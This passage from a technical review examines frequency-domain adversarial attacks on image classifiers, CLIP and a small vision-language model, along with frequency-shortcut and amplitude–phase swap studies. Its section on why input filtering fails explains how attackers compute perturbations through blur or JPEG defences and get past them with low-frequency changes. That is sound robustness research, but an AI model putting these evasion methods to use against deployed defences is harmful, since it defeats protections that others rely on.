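Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended these tests to CLIP, a model that combines images with text. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its embedding (its internal representation) with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog". In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, they ran PGD inside one frequency band at a time and measured how far the embedding moved. Attacks in middle and high bands moved it a long way, while those in low bands had little effect, especially at budgets below 4/255. A low-frequency attack needed a budget of 16/255 to match the damage of a high-frequency attack at 2/255, and it left visible wavy patterns.

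Part of that gap arises because the low band contains far fewer frequencies. A disc with a radius of 30 cycles, roughly their low band, covers 6% of the frequency map of a 224-pixel image, and the region outside it holds about 17 times as many waves. If a linear model were equally sensitive to all frequencies, an attack confined to the disc would need about four times the budget to do the same damage as one confined to the region outside. Nie and colleagues found a factor of eight, so CLIP may well be more sensitive to finer detail, though by less than the raw comparison suggests.

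They also report that 89–90% of the gradient's energy lies at middle and high frequencies in three versions of CLIP that take 224-pixel images, and 95% in a version that takes 336-pixel images. These figures need the same correction. If the low band ends at 40 cycles, the radius of the filter in their defence, a gradient with its energy spread evenly across all frequencies would have 90% of it outside that band at the smaller image size and 96% at the larger. If the low band ends at 30 cycles, those shares would be 94% and 97.5%. With either boundary, the gradient's energy is no more concentrated at high frequencies than an even spread would be, so the evidence for CLIP's extra sensitivity rests on the band-limited attacks.

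They also offer a theoretical reason, that the gradient of the attack opposes the gradient of a low-frequency constraint. In their derivation, the inner product of the two gradients is −‖J(Pδ)‖², where P keeps only the high frequencies of the perturbation δ, and J is the embedding's response to small changes in the input. This is negative whenever the high-frequency part of δ affects the embedding, but the sign doesn't show how much weaker the attack becomes without that part.

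*Same Answer, Different Representations* tested low- and high-frequency PGD on Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about pictures, and found them almost equally successful on 400 multiple-choice items. At 8/255, every version of the attack changed about 95% of the answers. Random noise at strengths from 1/255 to 16/255 changed roughly half the answers in every band, which is surprisingly high for noise, since rotating the images changed only 12% of the answers in the same paper.

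The results for CLIP and Qwen3-VL-2B may be compatible. When an attack changes 95% of answers, one band can't be much more effective than another, and the differences that Nie and colleagues found were clearest below 4/255. Testing Qwen3-VL-2B at 1/255 or 2/255 would show whether the bands are equally effective or whether 8/255 is large enough for an attack in any band to succeed.

In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who sees only the model's chosen label and needs a good starting direction to save queries. They analysed how sensitive models are to each band of the block DCT, and they draw the starting direction from a distribution based on the clean image's frequency statistics. This direction lay closer to the point where the label changes than a random one and matched the sign of the true gradient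 better. Photographs hold most of their energy at low frequencies, so the starting directions presumably do too. They report success on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CLIP, but later steps of the attack refine the starting direction, so the final success rates don't show which frequencies made the attack succeed.

### Why filtering the input fails

If a filter T, such as a blur, stands in front of a network h, the defended system computes h(Tx), and an attacker who knows about the filter can follow the gradient of the whole system. For a linear filter this is

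∇ₓ L(h(Tx), y) = Tᵀ · g

where g is the network's own gradient at the filtered image. When T is a low-pass filter, multiplying by Tᵀ removes the high frequencies from g, just as the mask does in a band-limited attack. The attacker no longer wastes budget on frequencies that the filter would delete. The defence can work only if the network is hard to fool at the frequencies that remain, and the attacks of Guo and colleagues show that ResNet-50 is not.

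A blur weakens most high frequencies without deleting them. Averaging each pixel with its neighbours in a 3×3 square multiplies a horizontal wave by (1 + 2cos(2π/λ))/3, where λ is the wavelength in pixels. A wave 16 pixels long keeps 95% of its strength, one 4 pixels long keeps a third, and only waves exactly 3 pixels long disappear. An attacker who computes the perturbation through such a blur therefore loses little effectiveness.

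JPEG is harder to differentiate because it rounds, and rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which is a form of gradient masking. The attacker can avoid this problem by using frequencies that JPEG hardly changes. In the JPEG standard's example table for brightness, the rounding step is 16 for the coefficient that represents a block's average and 99 for the coefficient of its finest wave. Shifting every pixel in a block by 2/255 changes the average coefficient by 16, a full step, so the shift survives rounding. If the image has no energy of its own in the finest wave, a perturbation there needs a root-mean-square size of more than 6/255 to avoid being rounded to zero.

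The attacker may not need to know about the filter. Sharma and colleagues tested four leading entries from a 2017 defence competition, each of which processed the image before passing it to an adversarially trained network. One used a trained denoiser, one resized and padded the image at random, one sheared, shifted, zoomed and rotated it, and one applied a median filter, a kind of smoothing. They computed perturbations on the network alone. Unrestricted perturbations lost much of their effect against the full defences, but low-frequency ones still worked. The low-frequency attack succeeded exactly as often against the winning entry, which used the denoiser, as it did with no denoiser. Guo and colleagues report that low-frequency perturbations also get past JPEG compression and a defence that reduces the number of brightness levels.

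Filtering helps against perturbations that rely on the frequencies it removes. Undefended CLIP lost all its accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Nie and colleagues found that a low-pass filter in front of it raised accuracy to 31% on general object datasets and 7% on scene datasets, compared with 79% and 37% on clean images. Their own defence, which uses the filtered image as a guide for correcting the input, reached 66% and 34%. However, the attack objectives they list depend only on CLIP's own embedding and not on the defence, so these figures are upper limits on its accuracy against an attacker who computed perturbations through the whole system.

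Maiya and colleagues also argue that tests of such defences have no clean control. If blocking high frequencies restores some accuracy, the natural control is to block low frequencies instead, but this lowers accuracy whether or not the image has been attacked, because low frequencies carry much of the information about the label.

Nie and colleagues tested the limits of their defence with an attack that adjusts the colours of the whole image, using a smooth curve for each channel. These changes survive low-pass filtering, so they also corrupt the filtered image that guides the defence. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 62.5% to 3.7%.

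## Whether networks classify from detail that people cannot see

Attacks show which frequencies can harm a network, but not which ones it uses to classify ordinary pictures. To study this, researchers split each picture into a low-frequency part and a high-frequency part, then test or train a network on one part alone. Training on one part can show that it contains enough information to predict the label, but a standard network may not use that information. Even if it does, that may not be why an attacker can fool it.

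### Splitting a picture at a radius

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, take the Fourier transform z of each colour channel x, place the lowest frequency at the centre of the map and cut the map at a distance r from the centre:

z_l(i, j) = z(i, j) if (i, j) lies within r of the centre, and 0 otherwise

z_h = z − z_l

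Transforming z_l and z_h back gives two pictures, x_l and x_h, which add up to the original.

The meaning of "high frequency" depends on the choice of r. On a 32×32 map, a radius of 4 puts only 49 of the 1,024 positions in the low part, a radius of 12 puts 441 there, and a radius of 16 leaves only the corners of the map in the high part. A "high-frequency" result at r = 4 therefore covers about 95% of the spectrum, including waves nearly eight pixels long, about a quarter of the picture's width.

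### Testing an ordinary network on each part

Wang and his co-authors trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and split test pictures into low- and high-frequency parts at r = 12. They show eight examples in which the network gave the right label to the high-frequency part, which people can barely see, and a wrong label to the low-frequency part, which looks almost identical to the original. In a blog post about the paper, *High-frequency component helps explain the generalization of convolutional neural networks* (2020), Wang reports that about 600 pictures, or 6% of the test set, behave this way. He argues that training gives networks no reason to use only low frequencies, but does not claim that they have a built-in tendency towards high ones.

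The examples show that a standard network can use high frequencies to classify some pictures. The evidence that people can't use them is weaker. It consists of how the filtered pictures look on the page, and most look nearly black because photographs have so little energy at high frequencies. Raising the contrast makes the detail visible, and a network can learn to raise the contrast itself.

In the same paper, the researchers also split pictures with singular value decomposition, which separates strong patterns from weak ones without reference to frequency. Far fewer pictures fitted the explanation, and they took this as a sign that the network was using more than random noise. They also tested an object detector on 5,000 photographs, splitting each at r = 128. Its mean average precision, a score for finding and labelling objects, was 35.6% on whole pictures, 27.5% on the low-frequency part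 and 10.7% on the high-frequency part. In 1,684 photographs, though, it recognised some objects better from the low-frequency part alone than from the whole picture.

Wang and colleagues also tracked accuracy on the filtered copies during training, to see which training methods increase the use of fine detail. Two methods increased it markedly. One was batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal signals for each batch of pictures, and the other was mixup, which trains on blends of two pictures. They conjecture that high-frequency signals are faint and that rescaling makes them easier to learn from. In line with this, batch normalisation did not always help networks trained only on the low-frequency part, and it helped less as the radius shrank.

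Maiya and colleagues used a finer version of the test. They removed one frequency at a time and recorded how far the network's score for a class moved:

O_f(x) = |h(x)^c − h(x without f)^c|

Here h(x)^c is the network's score for class c. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* used this measure on CIFAR-10 and concluded that adversarial training makes a network rely less on high frequencies and more on low ones. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, Maiya and colleagues later found that the measure was already skewed towards low frequencies under standard training. Some of that skew must come from the images, since removing a low frequency usually removes more energy than removing a high one.

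### Why training on filtered pictures gives a different answer

Filtering a picture removes information, but it also adds ripples beside the edges and alters the contrast, so the result is unlike the pictures the network was trained on. When an ordinary network fails on filtered pictures, either the missing information or the unfamiliar appearance could be responsible. Training a new network on filtered pictures removes this mismatch with the training data, but it measures how much a network can learn from a frequency band alone, not how much an ordinary network relies on that band.

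Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, ran both kinds of test on the same data. They made a low-pass copy of CIFAR-10 with a radius of 11 and a second copy from which they deleted a random tenth of all frequencies, the same ones in every picture. They chose filters that, in their judgment, left the objects recognisable. They trained a 200-layer network on each version and tested it on every version. The table gives the error rates.

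| Training pictures | Unfiltered test | Low-pass test | Randomly masked test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Low-pass | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Randomly masked | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three versions | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

Low-pass filtering raised the ordinary network's error by 18 percentage points. A network trained on low-pass pictures had an error rate on them only two points higher than the ordinary network's on ordinary pictures. Losing the detail above the cutoff therefore accounts for about two points of the increase, and the other 16 came from how the ordinary network had adapted to pictures that contain that detail. Those 16 points may reflect real use of the detail, or errors caused by filtered pictures being unlike the training pictures, and the experiment can't determine how much each contributed.

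The random mask makes the second possibility hard to dismiss, because it doubled the ordinary network's error without favouring any frequency band. The network trained on masked pictures did worst of all on low-pass ones. Jo and Bengio concluded that networks rely on the "surface statistical regularities" of their training pictures, whatever those are. *Dissecting the High Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) credits them with the first evidence of a bias towards higher frequencies, which is a stronger claim than these error rates support.

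For SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the low-pass filter had a much smaller radius of 4.25. Filtering raised the ordinary network's error from 1.9% to 8.3%, and training on low-pass pictures lowered it to 4.9%, so the lost information accounts for nearly half of the increase. Using a 92-layer network made little difference on either dataset.

Training and testing networks on filtered pictures shows how much information a frequency band contains. Yin and colleagues did this on ImageNet with extreme filters. Networks trained on only low-pass pictures, which looked like simple blobs of colour, still reached more than 30% accuracy. Those trained on only high-pass pictures reached more than 50%, although the researchers had to rescale the pictures to make the detail visible in print. Guessing among the 1,000 classes would score 0.1%, so both ends of the spectrum predict the label far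 better than chance. But these networks had no other cues to learn from, so their accuracy doesn't show how much a network with standard training uses either end. It also doesn't show that the high-pass networks used texture, because sharp contours survive high-pass filtering.

Wang and his co-authors seem to contradict this. They also trained networks on one part of the spectrum, but they used CIFAR-10 and tested on the original images. Networks trained on low frequencies scored 62% at r = 4 and 77% at r = 16. Those trained on high frequencies scored 20% at r = 4 and between 9% and 13% at the larger radii, where chance is 10%. They conclude that the low frequencies generalise much better.

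The high-frequency part may still contain information useful for classification, despite the near-chance scores. The networks trained on it were tested on whole photographs, in which coarse brightness patterns hold most of the energy, and they had never learned to handle those patterns. They would have needed a test on high-pass pictures to show what they had learned. Jo and Bengio's low-pass network could handle unfiltered pictures because restoring faint detail changes a blurred picture very little.

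### Removing a band during training

Maiya and colleagues instead removed frequencies during training and tested on normal pictures. They divided the 64 frequencies of the 8×8 block DCT into four bands of 16, from coarsest to finest. In each training run, they set a fixed share of one band's frequencies, picked at random, to zero. They tried nine shares for each of the four bands, which required 36 networks per dataset.

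Removing 90% of the lowest frequency band reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, about 10% on TinyImageNet and about 35% on ImageNet. Heavy removal from the highest band had little or no effect on TinyImageNet and ImageNet. An ImageNet network that never learned from the finest block frequencies classified about as well as one that had, which is evidence against the claim that networks rely on fine detail on the dataset that matters more in practice.

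The size of the gap between datasets needs careful interpretation because the lowest band holds different content in each. That band includes the average of every block, and these averages form a thumbnail of the picture. The thumbnail has 4×4 pixels on CIFAR-10, 8×8 on TinyImageNet and 28×28 on ImageNet, which is nearly the size of a CIFAR-10 picture. Removing it from an ImageNet picture takes away most of what would identify the object, while a CIFAR-10 picture keeps a good deal of the object in the next bands up.

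Deleting 90% of the low frequencies still leaves 10% of them. The CIFAR-10 networks trained for 350 passes over the data, so if the researchers drew new frequencies to delete on each pass, each low frequency would have been present in about 35 passes.

### Which frequencies networks learn first

Networks can memorise a training set whose labels have been shuffled, and Wang and his co-authors used this to study how networks use frequency as they learn. They trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with correct labels for 100 passes, and another on shuffled labels for the 300 passes it needed to reach a comparable training accuracy. During training, they measured each network's accuracy on low-pass filtered copies of its training images.

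After a single pass through the training data, the network trained on correct labels classified about 40% of the copies correctly at r = 4, while the one trained on shuffled labels had learned almost nothing that worked on them. The researchers infer that a network normally learns coarse content before fine detail, and that shuffled labels remove this order. They suggest that coarse content comes first because the labels came from people, who rely on coarse content.

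Low accuracy on blurred copies could mean that a network treats all frequencies equally, but it could as easily mean that the network has memorised individual pictures. Such a network may fail on any altered copy because it has learned only the exact pictures.

Later work has also cast doubt on the idea that networks learn low frequencies first. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) tested ResNet-50 (passes 10 and 195) and the transformer ViT-B/16 (passes 5 and 140) early and late in training on images blurred by different amounts. Neither network depended more on low frequencies early in training than late, whether it was naming a broad category or a specific class. The researchers had expected a greater dependence on low frequencies early in training.

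What a network learns first may depend on the dataset. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) built artificial 32×32 images in which one class contained frequencies from only one of four bands and the other classes contained frequencies from several. ResNet-18 learned the single-band class first, even when its band was the highest. So networks don't always learn low frequencies first, but start with whatever separates the classes most easily.

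### Frequency shortcuts

The 2023 group defines a frequency shortcut as a small set of frequencies that a network uses specifically to recognise a class. To find such sets, they trained networks on ten ImageNet classes. For each class, they removed one frequency at a time from the test pictures and ranked the frequencies by how much the loss rose without them. They then filtered the pictures of all ten classes to keep only the top 5% of those frequencies and counted how often the network gave that class's label.

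After filtering, ResNet-18 recognised 80% of zebras, compared with 96% before. It also labelled 12% of the pictures of other classes "zebra", up from 0.2%. The pattern was similar for "container ship": the network recognised 54% of the filtered ships and gave the label to 19% of the other filtered pictures. It recognised no filtered wagons. The researchers regard the zebra and container-ship shortcuts as texture. When they trained ResNet-18 on pictures repainted in random styles, as Geirhos and colleagues had done, it developed a shortcut for "Siamese cat" that they regard as shape. That network recognised 98% of the filtered Siamese cats but also gave the label to 55% of the other filtered pictures.

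Shortcuts need not be fine texture, since neither the surviving frequencies nor the features they encode are confined to one end of the spectrum. A high false-alarm rate is ambiguous, though, because a network may tend to assign images missing 95% of their frequencies to the same class, whichever frequencies remain. Keeping a random 5% of frequencies instead would show whether the choice of frequencies matters.

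The group also argued that shortcuts stop a network from learning better cues. On a new test set of drawings, paintings, toys and the like, they paired "zebra" with "horse", which has the same shape without the stripes. ResNet-18 classified 3% of the horses as zebras, compared with an average acceptance rate of 37% across all ten classes. But VGG-16 also classified only 3% of the horses as zebras, and it had no zebra shortcut by their measure, since it recognised just 6% of filtered zebras. Something other than the shortcut must therefore explain at least some of the failure. Rejecting the horses is also arguably correct, since a horse is not a zebra.

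Testing frequencies one at a time can miss sets that only work together, and is very slow on a large dataset. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, from the same group, replaced this method with a staged search. At each stage, the program draws random 60% samples of the frequency map, scores each by the network's loss on images containing only those frequencies, and passes the best samples on to a finer stage. After six stages, about 5% of the map remains. A search over all 1,000 ImageNet classes took 220 hours, against an estimated 8,500 for the older method.

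Convolutional networks and transformers both learned shortcuts on ImageNet, so the small local filters of convolutional networks can't be the only cause. Most of the shortcuts matched texture. They helped on new test sets that preserve texture and hurt on sketches and artistic renditions. Repeated searches for the frequencies important to a class did not always find the same set, even when the resulting features looked alike, so a map of those frequencies is one of several possible.

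Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, found shortcuts in low frequencies, whereas the popular explanation predicts them in high frequencies. They studied tissue slides, textiles, ground surfaces, AI-generated pictures, galaxies and satellite images, most of which have no object outline to recognise. They applied the DCT to each whole picture, deleted frequencies diagonal by diagonal and retrained the network from scratch for every level of deletion.

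Deleting the lowest frequencies from both training and test pictures raised accuracy by up to 10%. On CIFAR-10 the gain was 0.6%, barely more than the variation between runs. For the textiles, the best setting deleted 17 diagonals, or 153 of the 50,176 frequencies in a 224×224 picture. Networks trained on unfiltered pictures based most of their decisions on a few of these lowest frequencies, which the paper links to shading and camera effects. Because each network was retrained on filtered pictures, a mismatch between training and test pictures can't explain the gain. The finer frequencies held more useful information, which standard training did not fully use.

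Mild fog, an ordinary kind of image damage that changes mainly low frequencies, cut the accuracy of the unfiltered networks by up to 70%, while mild blur had little effect. Deleting the low frequencies recovered up to 40% under fog.

Fine detail matters where classes differ in small features. *Plug, Play, and Fortify* (2026) applied low-pass and high-pass filters of seven sizes to the 518×518 images of a fine-grained classification task. Accuracy collapsed under the strongest low-pass filters and fell much more gradually under high-pass ones. Reliance on fine detail therefore depends partly on the task, and a result from one dataset is weak evidence about a network trained on another.

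### Whether the reliance causes adversarial errors

Jo and Bengio began from the puzzle of adversarial examples, but none of their experiments included an attack, so linking their results to attacks requires a separate argument. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue generally that networks learn features that predict the label well but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Haohan Wang and colleagues proposed that high-frequency signals are such features.

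Their formal argument assumes that a person gives an image x and its low-frequency part x_l the same label, and that the network gives them different labels. If the perturbation budget ε is larger than the distance between x and x_l, then x_l is a permitted perturbation of x. The network can't label both correctly, so it can't be both accurate and robust on x.

The condition on ε is hard to meet. If the bright stripe in the earlier 32-pixel picture is pure white on pure black, cutting the picture at r = 12 changes the pixels beside each edge by about 32/255, four times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255. Only edges with a quarter of that contrast or less would stay within the limit. The argument also shows only that some such picture exists, and it uses a fixed filter, so it doesn't explain why an attacker succeeds on nearly every picture with changes of 8/255.

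The experimental link runs through convolution kernels, the small grids of weights that a convolutional network slides over the picture. Convolving a picture with a kernel multiplies their Fourier transforms, F(w ∗ x) = F(w) · F(x), so a first-layer kernel with little strength at high frequencies passes little fine detail to the rest of the network. Such a kernel looks smooth, meaning that neighbouring weights are similar. The researchers saw that adversarially trained networks had smoother first-layer kernels than standard ones. They then smoothed the kernels of finished networks by adding to each weight a multiple ρ of its eight neighbours:

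w(i, j) ← w(i, j) + ρ · Σ w(h, k)

Smoothing with ρ = 1 lowered the standard network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures from 85.6% to 63.1%. It raised the network's accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.03, roughly 8/255, from 0.3% to 8.6%. That is still below the 10% expected from guessing, though the paper presents it as an improvement in robustness. At the same budget, smoothing lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 40.3% to 33.7%. At 0.09, about 23/255, it raised that network's accuracy from 3.8% to 13.1%, which is also close to guessing.

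The small gain is expected from the algebra. Smoothing a kernel w with a blur b and applying it to an image x gives (w ∗ b) ∗ x = w ∗ (b ∗ x), which is the original kernel applied to a blurred image. The match is only approximate here because the researchers kept the smoothed kernels at their original 3×3 size. Kernel smoothing is therefore close to blurring the network's input, and an attacker can compute a perturbation through a blur.

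In his 2020 post, Wang reports that further attempts, including penalties that kept the kernels smooth throughout training, brought only marginal improvements. He concludes that robust networks tend to have smooth kernels but that smooth kernels don't make a network robust, and that high frequencies are one of several sources of the vulnerability. Networks that filtered high frequencies out of the input resisted most attacks, but he attributes that to gradient masking.

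Training on low-pass filtered images is a more direct check, because the network then has no high-frequency cues to learn. Huang, Lin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way, and it still lost almost all its accuracy under PGD attack.

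## Separating amplitude from phase

Filtering removes both a wave's strength (amplitude) and its position (phase). Amplitude and phase experiments keep every wave and change only one of those properties. They give another way to test the reliance claim, because people recognise a picture mainly from its phase, while the amplitude spectrum works much like a simple description of texture. A network that relied on amplitude would depend on information that people use little when recognising pictures.

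### What each spectrum carries

The signals 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 0 differ only in the position of their single bright sample. The Fourier transform of the first is 1, 1, 1, 1 and that of the second is 1, −i, −1, i. All eight numbers have magnitude 1, so the amplitude spectra are identical. The phases are all 0° for the first signal and 0°, −90°, 180° and 90° for the second. Someone who had only the amplitudes could not tell where the bright sample was. Setting every phase to zero and inverting the transform gives 1, 0, 0, 0 in both cases, because all the waves then peak at the first sample.

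Much the same happens with photographs. Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues (1979) describe an image rebuilt from its amplitudes alone as a small bright region near the origin that does not resemble the original. The phase-only version gives every wave the same strength, which makes the fine waves far stronger relative to the coarse ones than they are in photographs. It often looks like a high-pass filtered copy with noise added.

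In *The Importance of Phase in Signals*, Oppenheim and Lim (1981) reported that phase alone often preserves many of a signal's important features. Piotrowski and Campbell (1982) combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another, and the result looked much more like the image that supplied the phases. An edge forms only where waves of many frequencies line up, and their phases determine where that happens. Tadmor and Tolhurst (1993), among others, found that how much amplitude and phase each affect what people see depends on the image, and phase does not always dominate.

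The amplitude spectrum records how much contrast an image has at each scale and orientation. *PhaseCLIP* (2026), a method for classifying satellite images, describes this as showing how much texture there is but not where. Most models of how people tell textures apart use the same information. But it doesn't fully describe texture, since a brick wall has sharp edges that depend on phase. Experiments that combine one object's shape with another's texture, covered in a later section, therefore measure something related to, but different from, reliance on amplitude or phase.

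### The swap test

To find out which spectrum a network uses, a researcher takes two images of different classes, transforms each colour channel of both, and combines the amplitudes of image a with the phases of image b:

x̃ = F⁻¹( |F(a)| · e^(i·phase of F(b)) )

Here F is the Fourier transform and F⁻¹ its inverse. If the network gives x̃ the label of b, the phase donor, its label matches what people usually see. If it gives the label of a, the amplitude donor, it is using information that people mostly ignore. Any other label may mean that the network needs both spectra, or that x̃ is too unusual for it to classify.

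The four-sample signals show what swapping amplitude and phase does to an image. Combining the amplitudes of 1, 1, 0, 0 with the phases of 0, 1, 0, 0 gives 0.5, 1.21, 0.5, −0.21. The peak is in the same place as in the signal that supplied the phases, but it has blurred into its neighbours, and the last value is below 0, the value for black.

The amplitude at frequency zero is the sum of all the pixel values in a channel, so the amplitude donor also supplies the average colour. A network that labels a bird "frog" after a swap may have responded only to the frog picture's greens and browns, not its texture. Keeping the phase donor's average colour would separate the two explanations.

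### The claim that networks lean on amplitude

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Amplitude-Phase Recombination*, argue that convolutional networks rely too much on amplitude, and that this explains both their sensitivity to image damage and their overconfidence on unfamiliar images. In their leading example, they combined the phases of a picture of a revolver with the amplitudes of a picture of a jigsaw puzzle. The network answered "jigsaw puzzle", although the revolver is still visible. In four more pairs of small images, two from CIFAR-10 and two from the house-number dataset SVHN, exchanging the amplitudes also exchanged the network's answers.

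These examples are hand-picked, and the paper doesn't measure human performance or report how often networks follow the amplitude donor. Tan, Kawamoto and Kera (2023), in *Exploiting Frequency Spectrum of Adversarial Images for General Robustness*, found CIFAR-10 swap images heavily perturbed and hard for people to recognise. They did not test people either, so the claim that people would answer by phase at this image size rests on inspection of a few figures.

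Chen and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images rebuilt from partial spectra. They paired four versions of the amplitude spectrum (complete, low, middle and high frequencies) with the same four versions of the phase spectrum. Accuracy was best when the two came from the same band, so the network could learn from both. Changing the amplitudes affected accuracy more than changing the phases did, and they concluded that training depends more on amplitude. But a wave with zero amplitude has no phase, so they set the missing amplitudes to 1 instead of 0. Their networks therefore learned from images that, unlike photographs, had a constant amplitude over much of the spectrum.

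They support the link to image damage by plotting amplitude spectra. The spectra of attacked and noisy images differed from those of clean images at middle and high frequencies but not at low ones. They argue that the damage leaves the phases mostly intact, but the plots show only amplitudes. A perturbation wave a tenth as strong as the photograph's wave at the same frequency can shift the phase of the photograph's wave by at most about 6°, while a perturbation wave stronger than the photograph's can shift it to any angle. Photographs have little energy at high frequencies, so noise scrambles the phases there as well as the amplitudes.

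In a cleaner comparison, Tan and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on swap images from CIFAR-10 and tested it on unaltered ones. Accuracy was 92.7% when each training image carried the label of its phase donor and 51.7% when it carried the label of its amplitude donor, against 94.1% for ordinary training. So amplitude predicts the class far better than guessing but much less well than phase. A network trained on images whose amplitudes were all set to 1 still reached 87.2%. As with filtered pictures, an ordinary network may not use the two spectra in the proportions these accuracies suggest.

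### Amplitude-phase recombination

Chen and colleagues turned the swap into a training method called amplitude-phase recombination, or APR. APR-P replaces an image's amplitudes with those of another training image but keeps the original phase and label, which makes amplitude an unreliable cue. APR-S swaps amplitudes between two copies of the same image, each randomly altered by operations such as rotation and shearing. APR-SP combines both.

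The method helps against common corruptions. CIFAR-10-C applies 15 kinds of damage at five strengths to the CIFAR-10 test images, and APR-SP lowered four networks' average error on these images from 29.0% to 10.0%. AugMix, which mixes randomly altered copies of an image, reached 12.5%. Scores on ImageNet-C measure error relative to AlexNet's. APR-SP lowered ResNet-50's score from 80.6 to 65.0, while error on clean images rose from 23.9% to 24.4%. The score fell from 79 to 55 for Gaussian noise and from 75 to 49 for fog, but stayed at 80 for zoom blur.

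Part of this gain comes from the altered copies. When Tan and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment, accuracy on corrupted images was 86.0% with standard training, 88.5% with the random alterations alone, and 90.0% with APR-S. The swap therefore added only 1.5 of the four points.

The adversarial evidence from Chen and colleagues is much more limited. They tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, all adversarially trained with the one-step attack, using AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of 8/255. APR-SP raised robust accuracy from 43.2% to 45.7% and clean accuracy from 83.3% to 84.3%. This comparison shows what APR adds to a defence that already works, but not whether less reliance on amplitude protects a network by itself.

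Tan and colleagues tested APR without adversarial training, using 20 steps of PGD at the same budget. Accuracy was 0.0% with standard training, 3.6% with APR-P and 0.9% with APR-SP, all below chance. Yet APR-SP had the best accuracy on corrupted images of the methods they compared, at 90.1%. A network can therefore learn to tolerate changes in amplitude and become much more robust to corruptions while remaining about as easy to attack.

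Combining APR with stronger adversarial training did not reproduce the gain either. With PGD training, APR-P raised accuracy under PGD from 44.4% to 44.7%, but clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 65.5%. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises any change in the network's output, APR-P lowered accuracy under PGD from 43.1% to 33.9%.

Swapping amplitudes also changes an image far more than an adversarial perturbation does. If one image has an average brightness of 40% and the other 60%, the swap shifts each image's average by 51/255, more than six times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255. A network can fail under such a change for reasons unrelated to its failure on adversarial perturbations.

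### Which half of an adversarial image does the damage

Tan, Kawamoto and Kera (2022), in *Adversarial amplitude swap towards robust image classifiers*, brought the test closer to real attacks by swapping the amplitude spectra of a clean image and its attacked version. An adversarial amplitude image combines the attacked amplitudes with the clean phases, and an adversarial phase image combines the clean amplitudes with the attacked phases. They attacked networks that had standard training on CIFAR-10 and measured the error on each kind of image.

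| Network | Full PGD attack | Attacked phase, clean amplitude | Attacked amplitude, clean phase | Clean image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.9% | 76.4% | 37.8% | 5.2% |
| WideResNet-40-2 | 99.8% | 76.5% | 36.0% | 6.0% |
| DenseNet | 100.0% | 87.4% | 50.4% | 6.6% |

The attacked phases did about twice as much damage as the attacked amplitudes. The opposite result would seem more likely if networks were easy to fool because they relied on amplitude. The gap was smaller with the one-step attack, where ResNet-18's error was 27.0% for phase and 22.6% for amplitude.

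The result doesn't prove that networks are more sensitive to phase, though, because the way the waves combine would favour the phase half anyway. Suppose a network responds linearly, each wave of the perturbation lines up with the network's gradient, and its phase relative to the photograph's wave at that frequency is random. On average, where the photograph's wave is much stronger than the perturbation's, the amplitude half and the phase half each keep half of the perturbation's effect on the output. Where the two waves are equally strong, the phase half has 1.5 times the effect of the amplitude half, and where the photograph's wave is much weaker, it has twice the effect. When an image combines adversarial amplitudes with clean phases, the clean phases put some of the added energy in the wrong places.

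The attack's step size is also uncertain. The 2022 paper reports a PGD step size of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25/255. That is more than the full width of a ±8/255 budget, so each step moves every pixel value to one edge of the budget and PGD can't make fine adjustments. The 2023 paper reports the same error rates but a step size of 2/255, and it is unclear which setting produced them.

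Both papers also split the perturbation after the attack has finished, as Huang, Lin and colleagues did with frequency bands, so neither shows how much harm an attacker could do by changing only amplitude or only phase. A direct test would run PGD twice with the same L2 budget, once with the phases held fixed and once with the amplitudes held fixed.

### Training on the swapped images

Tan and colleagues then used these images in place of ordinary adversarial images during adversarial training. They expected the adversarial amplitude images to work best, because the clean phases would teach the network an image's content while the changing amplitudes taught it to resist attack. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for networks trained equally on clean images and one kind of PGD-based image. The 2022 network is ResNet-18 and the 2023 network is ResNet-50.

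| Images added to clean ones | 2022, clean | 2022, under PGD | 2023, clean | 2023, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial | 85.0% | 53.9% | 84.7% | 54.3% |
| Adversarial amplitude | 90.1% | 47.9% | 89.3% | 60.4% |
| Adversarial phase | 88.1% | 44.0% | 86.9% | 56.8% |

Both papers reported better clean accuracy with the swapped images, but their robustness results differ. Training on adversarial amplitude images lowered accuracy under PGD by six points in the 2022 paper and raised it by six in the 2023 paper. The 2023 network's accuracy under PGD is also well above the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues' network kept under a similar attack. However, it was 14 points lower than under the one-step attack, compared with a seven-point drop for the network trained on ordinary adversarial images. Such a gap can mean that a stronger attack would lower accuracy further, and neither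 paper used AutoAttack.

The benefit was clearest in training with the one-step attack, which can lead to catastrophic overfitting, where the network learns to resist that attack but remains defenceless against others. In the 2022 experiments, ResNet-18 trained on clean and one-step adversarial images kept 3.4% accuracy under PGD. Using adversarial amplitude images raised this to 30.6%, and using adversarial phase images raised it to 33.5%.

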